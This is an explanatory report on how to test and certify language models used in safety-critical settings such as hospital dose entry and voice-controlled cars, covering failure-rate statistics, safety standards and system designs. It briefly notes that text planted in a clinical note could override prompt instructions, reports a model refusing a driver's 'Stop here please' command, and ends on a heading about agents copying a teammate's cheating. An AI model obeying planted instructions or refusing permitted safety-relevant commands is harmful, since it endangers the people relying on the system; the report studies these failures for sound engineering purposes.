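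Requirements like this have a practical basis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a rate of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The same reasoning applies to hospitals that share a model. If 1,000 hospitals each process 200,000 notes a year, one wrong dose per 100,000 notes adds up to 2,000 wrong doses a year.

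Repairing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the remaining faults would show up so rarely. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

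Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure and the engineers had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. Testers would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of completing a billion more.

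Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not tightly enough for aircraft electronics. How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect. Engineers sometimes attribute a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, to Littlewood and Strigini, who deny having set one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). If the evidence is too weak for the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society can openly accept more risk, use the system with limited confidence, or not use it.

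Daniels and Tudor go further and reject statistical failure rates for most software, partly because the chance of failure may not stay constant. A program with a faulty 16-bit counter could give 65,535 right answers in a row and then a wrong one. The warning is fair, but the hospital can keep one note from affecting the next by processing each in a fresh session. Their objection also leaves open how to choose between other forms of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini had already answered such critics in 2011, arguing that deciding whether one set of development practices is safer than another means asking how often the resulting systems fail.

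### Cheap tests and expensive answers

Testing time is less of a problem for a language model than for Butler and Finelli's aircraft system. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But they added that, in practice, someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and this often takes much longer than producing the answer.

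Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that doubts about the person or program judging the answers then become the limiting factor. Their description fits the dose-entry tool well. Running it on 300,000 old notes at two cents each costs $6,000, and many copies can run at once. Having a pharmacist check the results at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours and cost $600,000.

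Once the pharmacists have settled the correct doses, the hospital can use the same notes to test later models with much less work. But it shouldn't keep testing versions until one passes. If it tested 20 versions that all had an error rate of one in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the 3,000-note test by luck.

### Related errors and a changing model

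The rule of three assumes that each test adds independent evidence. If the hospital runs each of 300 notes ten times, it has 3,000 results, but it may have little more evidence about new notes than 300 results would give. The bound is then closer to one in 100 than to one in 1,000.

Different notes can be related as well. Suppose the 3,000 notes come from 30 doctors who wrote 100 each, and errors on the same doctor's notes have a correlation of 0.05. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent notes is

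$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.05} \approx 504,$$

so a clean test supports only about one error in 170. The hospital would learn more from 3,000 notes by 1,000 doctors. It can't easily measure the correlation from a clean test, because there are no errors to compare.

The rule also assumes that the component stays the same. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier results. Collecting the hospital's 300,000 results from live use would take 18 months, and the provider might retire the model before then. Testing on old notes would be faster, but the result still wouldn't cover a later fault in the provider's service.

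### When the judge misses errors

To avoid paying pharmacists for 10,000 hours, the hospital might have a second language model compare each dose with the note. Suppose this judge misses a share $m$ of the wrong doses. If it passes all $n$ notes, the test supports only

$$p \le \frac{3}{(1-m)\,n}.$$

The hospital could estimate $m$ by planting wrong doses. If the judge misses 100 of 500 planted errors, $m$ is about 20%. With that small correction, 300,000 passes support a claim of one in 80,000 instead of one in 100,000.

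But the judge may miss a much larger share of the tool's own errors. Suppose an abbreviation appears in 400 of the 200,000 notes written each year, and the tool and the judge always misread it in the same way. The true error rate is then at least one in 500. The judge passes all 400 notes, so the hospital claims an error rate of one in 80,000, which is at least 160 times too low. The planted errors did not reveal the problem because they were changed digits rather than misread abbreviations.

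A longer test with the same judge would only make the false claim look stronger. Zhao warns that agreement between judges cannot expose a bias they share, and recommends having experts check a sample of cases from each important group. In the hospital, pharmacists would need to check some of the notes the judge passed, not just those it flagged. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen passed notes and found no errors, the claim would be back to about one in 1,000, regardless of the judge's results on the other 297,000.

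### Adding earlier evidence

The hospital usually knows something about the tool before the test, for example from using an earlier version. Bayesian methods describe this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior works like $b$ extra hours of failure-free running, so that

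$$R(t) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}.$$

If engineers want to claim a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, $b$ has to be 999,000, so almost all of their confidence comes from what they believed before testing.

A good record with similar products rarely justifies such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 92% after ten projects. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long clean test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

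Experts may also be wrong about how good a system is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat doubt about an expert's claim as part of the calculation. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists are 99% sure that the tool's error rate is at most one in 100,000, but have no idea how bad it might be otherwise. In the worst case it would then fail on every note, and the probability of an error on the next note would be

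$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.01.$$

The 1% of doubt contributes about a thousand times as much risk as the error rate they are confident about.

A clean test rules out this worst case, since a tool that always failed couldn't pass. After 3,000 clean notes, the most pessimistic prior that fits the pharmacists' opinion gives an error probability of about one in 89,000 for the next note. If they had been only 50% sure, the same calculation would give about one in 9,700. The hospital should be able to explain what the 99% confidence is based on. Tests of an earlier model are weak support for it if the new model has different weights.

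### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues brought several of these ideas together for language models in November 2025. Their method, HIP-LLM (short for hierarchical imprecise probability), divides a model's work into domains, such as programming, and then into subdomains. For each subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, it starts from the number of tasks the model got right and estimates the probability of success,

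$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu_i \nu_i,\ (1-\mu_i)\,\nu_i\big).$$

The beta distribution is a flexible way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Here $\mu_i$ is the expected success rate in the domain, and $\nu_i$ sets how closely its subdomains should resemble one another. Because they share these two numbers, results in one subdomain also affect the estimates for the others. The overall probability of success weights each subdomain by its share of actual use,

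$$p = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\, \theta_{ij},$$

where $W_i$ is the domain's share of all tasks and $\Omega_{ij}$ is the subdomain's share of the domain.

Assessors can specify a range of priors instead of a single one. For example, they might believe that the success rate is between 80% and 90%, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 past observations would give them. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors in this range and reports the range of results.

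Sharing information between wards helps when a ward has few notes, but it could hide a dangerous exception. If the tool does well on most wards, the estimate for a small clinic moves towards the success rate on those wards, even if the tool does much worse at the clinic because of its unusual insulin abbreviations. The hospital would be safer testing such a clinic separately.

The team tried the method on four older models, using two sets of programming problems and two reading tests. The expected probability of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%. At those rates, ten tasks in a row would all succeed only about 11% to 25% of the time.

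The mix of tasks could greatly affect a model's overall success rate. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on the other. If the harder test's share of the tasks rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's overall success rate would fall from about 87% to about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change would lower the rate only from about 89% to 85%.

The GPT-4o figures may contain a mistake. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an overall success rate of at least 80% for every model and rank GPT-4o second, but applying their own weights for all four tests to GPT-4o's published scores gives about 68%. The arithmetic of changing the mix is still correct, but the example is poor evidence about GPT-4o.

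The team also compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods in simulations where it knew the true success rate, 58.6%. With 1,900 tests, and weights based on the size of each dataset, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%. A basic method that treated every subdomain separately gave 57.3%. HIP-LLM was thus no more accurate, but it did show how much the answer depended on the prior. With 19,000 tests the prior made little difference. (In the preprint, two of HIP-LLM's central estimates for the larger simulation lie outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results need correcting.)

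None of these experiments involved failure rates near one in 1,000. At rates that low, even a large test may produce no errors, and the prior matters far more than it did in the simulations. HIP-LLM also assumes that the model handles each task in a new session. The team examined this assumption by asking 300 questions in one long conversation, but then represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate, which doesn't show what happens when one error makes the next more likely.

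### One model, many failure rates

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, concludes that a language model has no single reliability. Customers send it different requests and may disagree about what counts as a failure. An empty dose field is a minor nuisance in a hospital with a pharmacist on duty but could delay treatment in a hospital without one.

Even a detailed operational profile can miss how users word their requests. It might record how often doctors prescribe metoprolol twice a day, but not whether they write "bd", "twice daily" or "morning and evening". Zhao proposes adding a second distribution for the ways a particular group of users expresses the same request. Artificial paraphrases alone would not be enough, because somebody has to show that they keep the original meaning and find out how often real users write that way.

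Zhao illustrates the approach with an invented customer-support service. The company will accept it only if, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the service yet, although the true rate may well be low enough. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce these figures. If the estimate stayed at 1.8%, testing about 1,500 conversations in total would bring the bound just below 2.5%.

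Nobody has tested the whole approach yet, and Zhao presents it as a research agenda. Zhao says that extending it to agents would require further work, because an agent's earlier actions change the conditions for its later ones. For small groups of users, there may be too little data for any useful estimate, and the report may have to conclude that the evidence does not support the claim.

A second hospital that bought the dose-entry tool could therefore use the first one's figure of one error in 1,000 only as a prior, discounted for differences between the two hospitals' notes. It would still need pharmacists to check a sample of its own.

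## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Checking a sample of notes can show how often the dose-entry tool fails, but safety assessors usually also want to know how engineers built the software. An integrator that rents a language model can't tell them much about how the provider built it. IEC 61508 illustrates this problem. Several industries have adapted the standard, though it doesn't apply to medical devices, which have their own standards.

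### Evidence from the development process

IEC 61508 concentrates on the development process because systematic failures are hard to quantify. The draft third edition of its part on software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), says that developers who meet all the requirements may treat the target failure rate for a safety function as achieved, even if no test could confirm it.

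Suppose a program must close a valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar. An engineer records this as a requirement, and a designer assigns it to one module. A programmer writes the line that compares the pressure with 10, and a tester checks it against pass and fail criteria that the team set in advance. An assessor can then trace the 10 bar limit from the requirement to the test result. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (The 61508 Association, 2023), a guide for assessors, requires a more independent reviewer for the test plan at higher safety integrity levels: another person at level 1, another department at level 2, and another organisation at levels 3 and 4.

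A language model has no such trail. It picked up the tendency to read "bd" as twice a day from its training text, and nobody wrote a requirement beforehand or a line of code to produce it. Even a provider that opened all its records couldn't supply the trail, and the integrator usually doesn't have those records. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508. None of the people Ladkin knew who were working on the standard's third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to satisfy that part.

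The process requirements come from industrial experience and judgement. The argument for them is roughly that software built this way has tended to work well enough, which doesn't prove that the software is safe. Language models have no comparable history in safety functions, so even a provider with an excellent training process would have little basis for claiming a particular failure rate.

### Bought-in software

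IEC 61508 offers engineers three ways to justify reusing software that somebody else wrote. They can show that its developers followed the standard, that it has proved reliable in earlier use, or that it passes a detailed assessment after development. A hosted general-purpose model cannot be justified the first way, because nobody trains such models to the standard.

Proof from earlier use is hard to establish for a language model, even if millions of people have already used it. In a specification for such claims, IEC (2016) requires engineers to document all the combinations of inputs that will occur in the new use, and to show that these occurred before with the same relative frequency. The hardware and the pattern of demand must also be identical. Engineers can group a pressure controller's possible inputs into ranges, but they can't do that with discharge notes. Other customers' questions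 about restaurant reviews provide very little evidence of how the model will perform for the hospital.

The hospital's own history with the tool would be better evidence, because the notes are similar. The 61508 Association's guide also asks for a record of faults, with a justified estimate of how many went unreported. A plausible wrong dose that nobody notices never gets into such a record. And a hosted model may retire after 15 months, while the guide lets engineers combine the histories of several versions only if they can justify it quantitatively. Two models with different weights are hardly two releases of the same program. (The 2016 specification covers only integrity levels 1 and 2. The draft third edition extends this kind of claim to levels 3 and 4.)

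Assessing software after it has been developed requires a precise specification and design, a review of all the code, and an account of every credible way the software can fail. The integrator must also show that functions it doesn't need can't interfere with the ones it does. A model that reads doses doesn't need to write poems or refuse requests, but nobody can cleanly remove these abilities from its weights. Downloading an open-weight model would solve part of the problem by letting the hospital keep the version and hardware fixed, but the hospital would still have to review billions of numbers instead of readable code.

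Engineers need a safety manual for the component whichever justification they choose. The manual sets out the exact configuration, the assumptions behind safe use, the known faults and the risks the integrator must handle. A model provider could write a useful part of it today without guaranteeing accuracy. But the manual's claims need evidence, and the guide doesn't allow software without that evidence in a safety-related system.

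### Documents written for machine learning

Some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, instead offers a way to classify it. The report, published in January 2024, assigns a usage level according to what the AI does:

- **A:** it runs inside the safety-related system.
- **B:** engineers use it only to develop that system.
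- **C:** it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** it is outside the safety function and so well separated that it can't affect it.

A separate scale sorts the technology into classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for developing and reviewing class I technology, only partly sufficient for class II, and don't work for class III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III.

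*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The AI, which is not a language model, estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. The paper assigns it to level D because a conventional controller shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the forecast. That classification is debatable, because the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The dose-entry tool would be in level C for the same reason if a separate program checked its doses, because each wrong entry would give that program another error to catch.

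TR 5469 contains no requirements. Those will come in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Ladkin expects it to explain how engineers can use a neural network enclosed in other safeguards. It was still unfinished in autumn 2026. ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the examples on 11 April, and *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, still lists the requirements as a project. The stated scope is AI technology in general, which doesn't exclude language models, but a hosted model might not be able to meet the requirements.

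The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, put the draft scope of the edition's general part out for comment. Under that scope, the standard applies to class I technology, and to class II technology in combination with TS 22440. The draft software part also lists class III, but does not explain how anyone would comply. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

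Carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It adds one life cycle for the AI component and another for its training data to the existing vehicle safety standards. It isn't restricted to particular machine-learning techniques, but a carmaker that uses someone else's language model can't write safety requirements for training data it has never seen. Ramesh, a General Motors researcher, says in the talk *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era* that the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 may include guidance on language models. A full standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is further off and became a preliminary project only in March 2026.

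Medical device makers have no such guidance for language models. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published advice on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but expressly excluded devices that use language models or other generative AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on what it calls learning assurance. In a March 2024 concept paper, it asks applicants to justify their training data, control the training process and show how well the trained model handles new inputs. EASA published a first regulatory proposal in November 2025. The approach suits a fairly small network that a manufacturer trains for one task, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, and then freezes. The buyer of a hosted language model could supply little of the evidence EASA asks for.

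### Regulators in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no separate approval route for medical devices that use generative models. It regulates software mainly by its intended use. Under its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The dose-entry tool would probably not qualify because it places an order instead of recommending one. US law also exempts software that transfers patient records without interpreting them, but this exemption wouldn't cover the tool if it has to interpret entries such as "bd".

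If the tool is a device, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective for that use. The FDA can approve a plan for later changes in advance, provided the manufacturer describes the changes and how it will test them. This works well for a company that retrains its own model every six months, but it is harder for an integrator whose provider retires a model on 60 days' notice, because the integrator may know nothing about the replacement when it writes the plan.

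In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance with Australian and other partner agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They also want operators to keep people accountable for the system and to be able to run the plant without the AI. The guidance isn't binding, but a plant operator who ignored it would have to explain that choice after an accident.

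### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that is a safety component of critical infrastructure, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The Act's "provider" of such a system is whoever puts the finished system on the market, so for the dose-entry tool the provider is the integrator, not the model's supplier.

The integrator must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't set a number, but the integrator must declare an accuracy figure in the instructions for use, even though the system's main component comes with no warranty of accuracy. The integrator must also design the system so that people can oversee it properly, which includes being able to override or stop it and staying aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

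A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the integrator on the information, technical access and help that the integrator needs in order to comply. This requirement could give the hospital's software company a reason to ask for more than the standard contract offers, such as notice of changes to the serving software. The requirement doesn't oblige the supplier to promise a failure rate.

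Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for integrators, with some exceptions for open-source models. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, the duties don't yet apply to a dose-entry tool that counts as a medical device.

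### A safety case for spoken driving commands

Many standards call for developers to present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. The hospital's main claim might be that automatic dose entry is acceptably safe on its general wards. Two smaller claims would be that wrong entries are rare, with the pharmacists' test as evidence, and that the hospital repeats the test whenever the model changes. A critic can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that the test contained no notes from the new burns unit.

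In June 2026, researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried this for a language model that controls a car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) presents their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format for safety cases. The main claim concerns the model-controlled feature in a particular vehicle and setting. The argument then focuses on one hazard, delayed steering, and two possible causes.

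One cause is that the model responds too slowly. The supporting claims cover the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continued testing and monitoring. The other cause is what ISO/PAS 8800 calls a failure of value alignment, meaning behaviour that doesn't fit human values or what people intend the system to do. Here the claims cover choosing a model, evaluating it and adding safeguards around it. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests several measures, but some, such as training the model on human feedback, are mostly controlled by the company that developed the model.

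The researchers gathered their evidence using Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One program transcribes what the driver says, a language model picks a matching action, and a script carries it out. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models, with ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They timed the responses and compared the chosen actions with those of a simple keyword rule. The distances below are calculated for a car travelling at 108 km/h.

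| Model | Average response | Distance travelled | Longest response | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 55 m | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 93 m | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 110 m | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 525 m | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for this job. That seems right for anything urgent, but how much delay the system can tolerate depends on what else is monitoring the road. A three-second wait might be harmless if the car otherwise drives itself and the passenger has only asked it to drive less aggressively.

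The agreement figures are less informative than they look, because the keyword rule is often a poor guide. For example, the rule maps "Please speed up" to a move into the left lane. All four models also chose that move, and each got credit for agreeing. The researchers caution that agreement doesn't mean the action was correct.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it couldn't assist with the request, which could cause a collision in a moving car. During Claude's test, the transcription program returned an empty text for a command to slow down and move to the right lane, and the car got an instruction to move left. In GPT-5.2's test, an English sentence came out in Welsh, and the system still chose an action. A safer design would have asked the driver to repeat the command. These are faults of the whole chain, and testing the language model alone on typed commands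 would have missed them.

The team set out only to show that such failures can occur, and one example is enough for that. The experiment can't establish how often they happen, because one refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%. The team also made a separate live recording for each model, so some of the differences between models may come from the transcription. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, so its refusal is weak evidence about current models.

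The safety case is incomplete, but its diagram is more useful to a carmaker than an average score because it shows what evidence is missing. Because the models make errors in choosing actions, a carmaker would have to evaluate and adapt a model thoroughly for its own vehicle. Nobody has established how a safety monitor would recognise a bad command in time. The claim about response times does not hold for most of the models. The case also covers only one hazard and leaves out others, such as planted instructions and invented facts.

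### Exclude the models or accept new evidence?

Ladkin's message represents one side of a dispute among safety engineers. Industries such as aviation have had software standards for decades, and Ladkin does not think language models will inevitably replace conventional code in critical systems. On this view, the standards work as intended when they keep language models out of safety functions, and engineers should use something simpler if nobody can specify what a component should do or explain why it behaves as it does.

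The other side accepts that the evidence is missing. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, acknowledges that developers can't show in the usual way that AI complies with conventional good practice, and concludes that they will need alternative safety arguments. British regulators can accept an argument from first principles where no recognised code of practice exists. The guidance lists ten areas such an argument should cover, including data, security and human factors, but advises caution where the consequences could be severe. Feakins and colleagues add that companies are already developing language models for vehicle control, so somebody has to work out how to assess them.

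The case for excluding the model is strongest where a simple device can detect the danger. A gas sensor and a conventional controller can shut down a hydrogen line without the forecast, so there is little reason to give that job to a neural network. The case is weaker for the hospital, because no simple device can determine which dose the prescriber meant. The realistic alternative there is a person, who also has no design specification and also makes mistakes. Excluding the model may leave patients no safer, depending on how often the model and the person each get the dose wrong.

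But the supporters of new evidence haven't settled how much would be enough. Ramesh sees two possible approaches for language models: make a human fully responsible, or verify each output as the system runs. Ramesh calls the first "Hide behind the human", and it does little for safety if the human has 548 notes to read in a day. Verifying an answer is often easier than producing it, but checking a dose also requires knowing what the prescriber meant. Large tests on real notes could support a modest claim about the error rate. No published standard specifies how large a test would make up for the missing development records, so for now an integrator and its assessor have to agree on the size themselves.

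## Which system designs reduce the harm a model error can do?

An integrator that can't show that a model's error rate is low enough can still limit the consequences of each error. Engineers have long built safe systems from parts that sometimes fail, and most of their methods also work for language models. A design that relies less on the model's output being right lets fewer errors cause harm, but it also leaves less of the task to the model.

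### Keeping the model out of the safety function

The strictest design gives the model no role in preventing accidents. On a hydrogen line, a language model might summarise alarms or suggest when to service a pump, while a gas sensor and a conventional controller close the valve by themselves. The model's output then can't keep the valve open, provided the model can't change the controller's settings. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* takes a similar approach to a robot that moves according to learned behaviour. Because AI isn't yet guaranteed to be reliable enough for safe operation, the institute designed a safety architecture around the part that controls the robot.

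The model can still increase how often the safety function has to act. Suppose the controller fails to close the valve in one of every 1,000 leaks. With one leak a year, an uncontrolled leak would occur once every 1,000 years on average. If bad maintenance advice from the model leads to 20 leaks a year, an uncontrolled leak would occur once every 50 years on average.

This design requires a separate sensor and controller. It can't be used for the dose-entry tool because no simple device can determine which dose the prescriber meant.

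### Advice and permitted actions

A less strict design lets the model advise while a person acts. This stops only the errors that the person notices, and it takes that person's time. The screen design also matters because it can make accepting the advice much easier than checking it, for example if the model fills in a whole medical order and the doctor only has to press "confirm".

If the model has to act, the integrator can restrict it to a short list of actions. For example, the hospital could allow its tool to order common tablets but not insulin, and never to cancel an existing order. The ordering system should enforce these limits through the tool's account permissions, because an instruction in the prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely, and text that an attacker plants in a note could override it.

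The model can still choose the wrong action from the list. In the experiment with spoken driving commands, all four models responded to "Please speed up" by choosing to move into the left lane, which was a permitted action. A short list also leaves more cases for people to handle, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

Forcing the output into a valid format gives even less protection. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows, each of them gets the new probability

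$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}.$$

Suppose a note says "continue usual lamotrigine" without giving a dose. The model assigns a 90% probability to leaving the field empty, 6% to 100 mg and 4% to other doses. If the format requires a number, the probability of 100 mg rises to 60%. The entry is then valid, and nothing in it shows that the most likely output was a blank. The format should therefore allow "not stated". Even then, it can't catch a wrong dose, because 5 mg and 50 mg are both valid entries.

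### A simple check before the output takes effect

An independent check is a part of the system outside the model that can detect or block a wrong output. One example is the short, provable program that blocks any dose above a drug's maximum. It could also reject any number that doesn't appear in the note.

These two rules would stop many tenfold overdoses and invented doses. They would not stop the tool from leaving a drug out, or from swapping the doses of two drugs in the same note if both doses were within the limits.

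Checks also block correct outputs. Suppose the program catches 100 of the tool's 200 wrong entries a year but also stops 1% of the correct ones. The pharmacists then get about 2,000 false alarms, or 20 for every error caught. Reviewing them takes only about 70 hours a year, but the pharmacists may stop taking the alarms seriously. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that false alarms often cause people to disregard an automated aid. A stricter check could therefore end up catching fewer errors.

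A check can catch more if it uses information the model didn't have. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a program that looks for confusion between left and right in radiology reports. It was 97.4% accurate using only text and 98.3% accurate when it could also query the image, or about a third fewer mistakes. If a report names the wrong side throughout, only the image can reveal the error. The hospital's program could similarly compare a new dose with the patient's earlier prescriptions, although it would also flag every deliberate change.

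### A fallback for refusals, delays and outages

The system also needs a safe way to continue when the model refuses a request, takes too long or is unavailable. In the hospital, any note without a valid entry after 30 seconds could go to a pharmacist. The right fallback depends on the process, because closing a valve is usually safe but stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous.

A fallback does not protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time. It mainly requires spare capacity. If the model is down for a day, the hospital has 548 notes to enter by hand, which takes about 18 hours at two minutes each. Staff also need regular practice, or they may lose the ability to do the work quickly.

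A second language model would be a cheaper fallback, but the hospital would have to test it as thoroughly as the first. If both models run on the same cloud platform, one outage could disable both.

### Two checks that miss the same error

Losing both models in one outage is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Checks can fail this way too. If two checks each miss 1% of wrong doses and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01% of wrong doses.

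Now suppose 30% of each check's misses have a cause that also defeats the other. With a miss rate $\varepsilon$ and a shared portion $\rho$, a formula from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\varepsilon^2 = 0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.31\%.$$

That is about 30 times as high. A tool that makes 200 errors a year would let through one undetected wrong dose about every 20 months instead of every 50 years. Adding more checks with the same shared weakness hardly helps, because the first term stays at 0.3%.

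### How often do different models make the same error?

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

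Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. The questions were from MMLU, which has a known error rate of several percent. If two models both give the correct answer to a question with a wrong key, they are counted as making the same error. This effect would be largest for the most accurate models, because they make few real errors.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

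Comparing models in pairs can make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. Their pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. Because the 5.2% figure rests on so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

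Combining models looks better in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated a 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the repeat, AI agents wrote the program in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 versions passed an entry test. In a million further tests, two or more of those versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

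Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, this compares the groups with an average version, and a customer may be able to identify a better one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting achieved less than half of the improvement expected from independent versions, and that no combination beat the best single model.

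When models disagree, an integrator can send the case to a person instead of settling it by vote. If two models read different doses in a note, for example, the system sends the note to a pharmacist, so an error gets through only when both models make the same one. The integrator has to measure how often that happens on its own inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls the use of different vendors weak evidence that models' errors are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data. It recommends measuring the correlation between errors again whenever a model changes.

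Models can miss the same problems as well as make the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked 11 AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. If their misses had been independent, the 11 systems would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many the systems would raise together.

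### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

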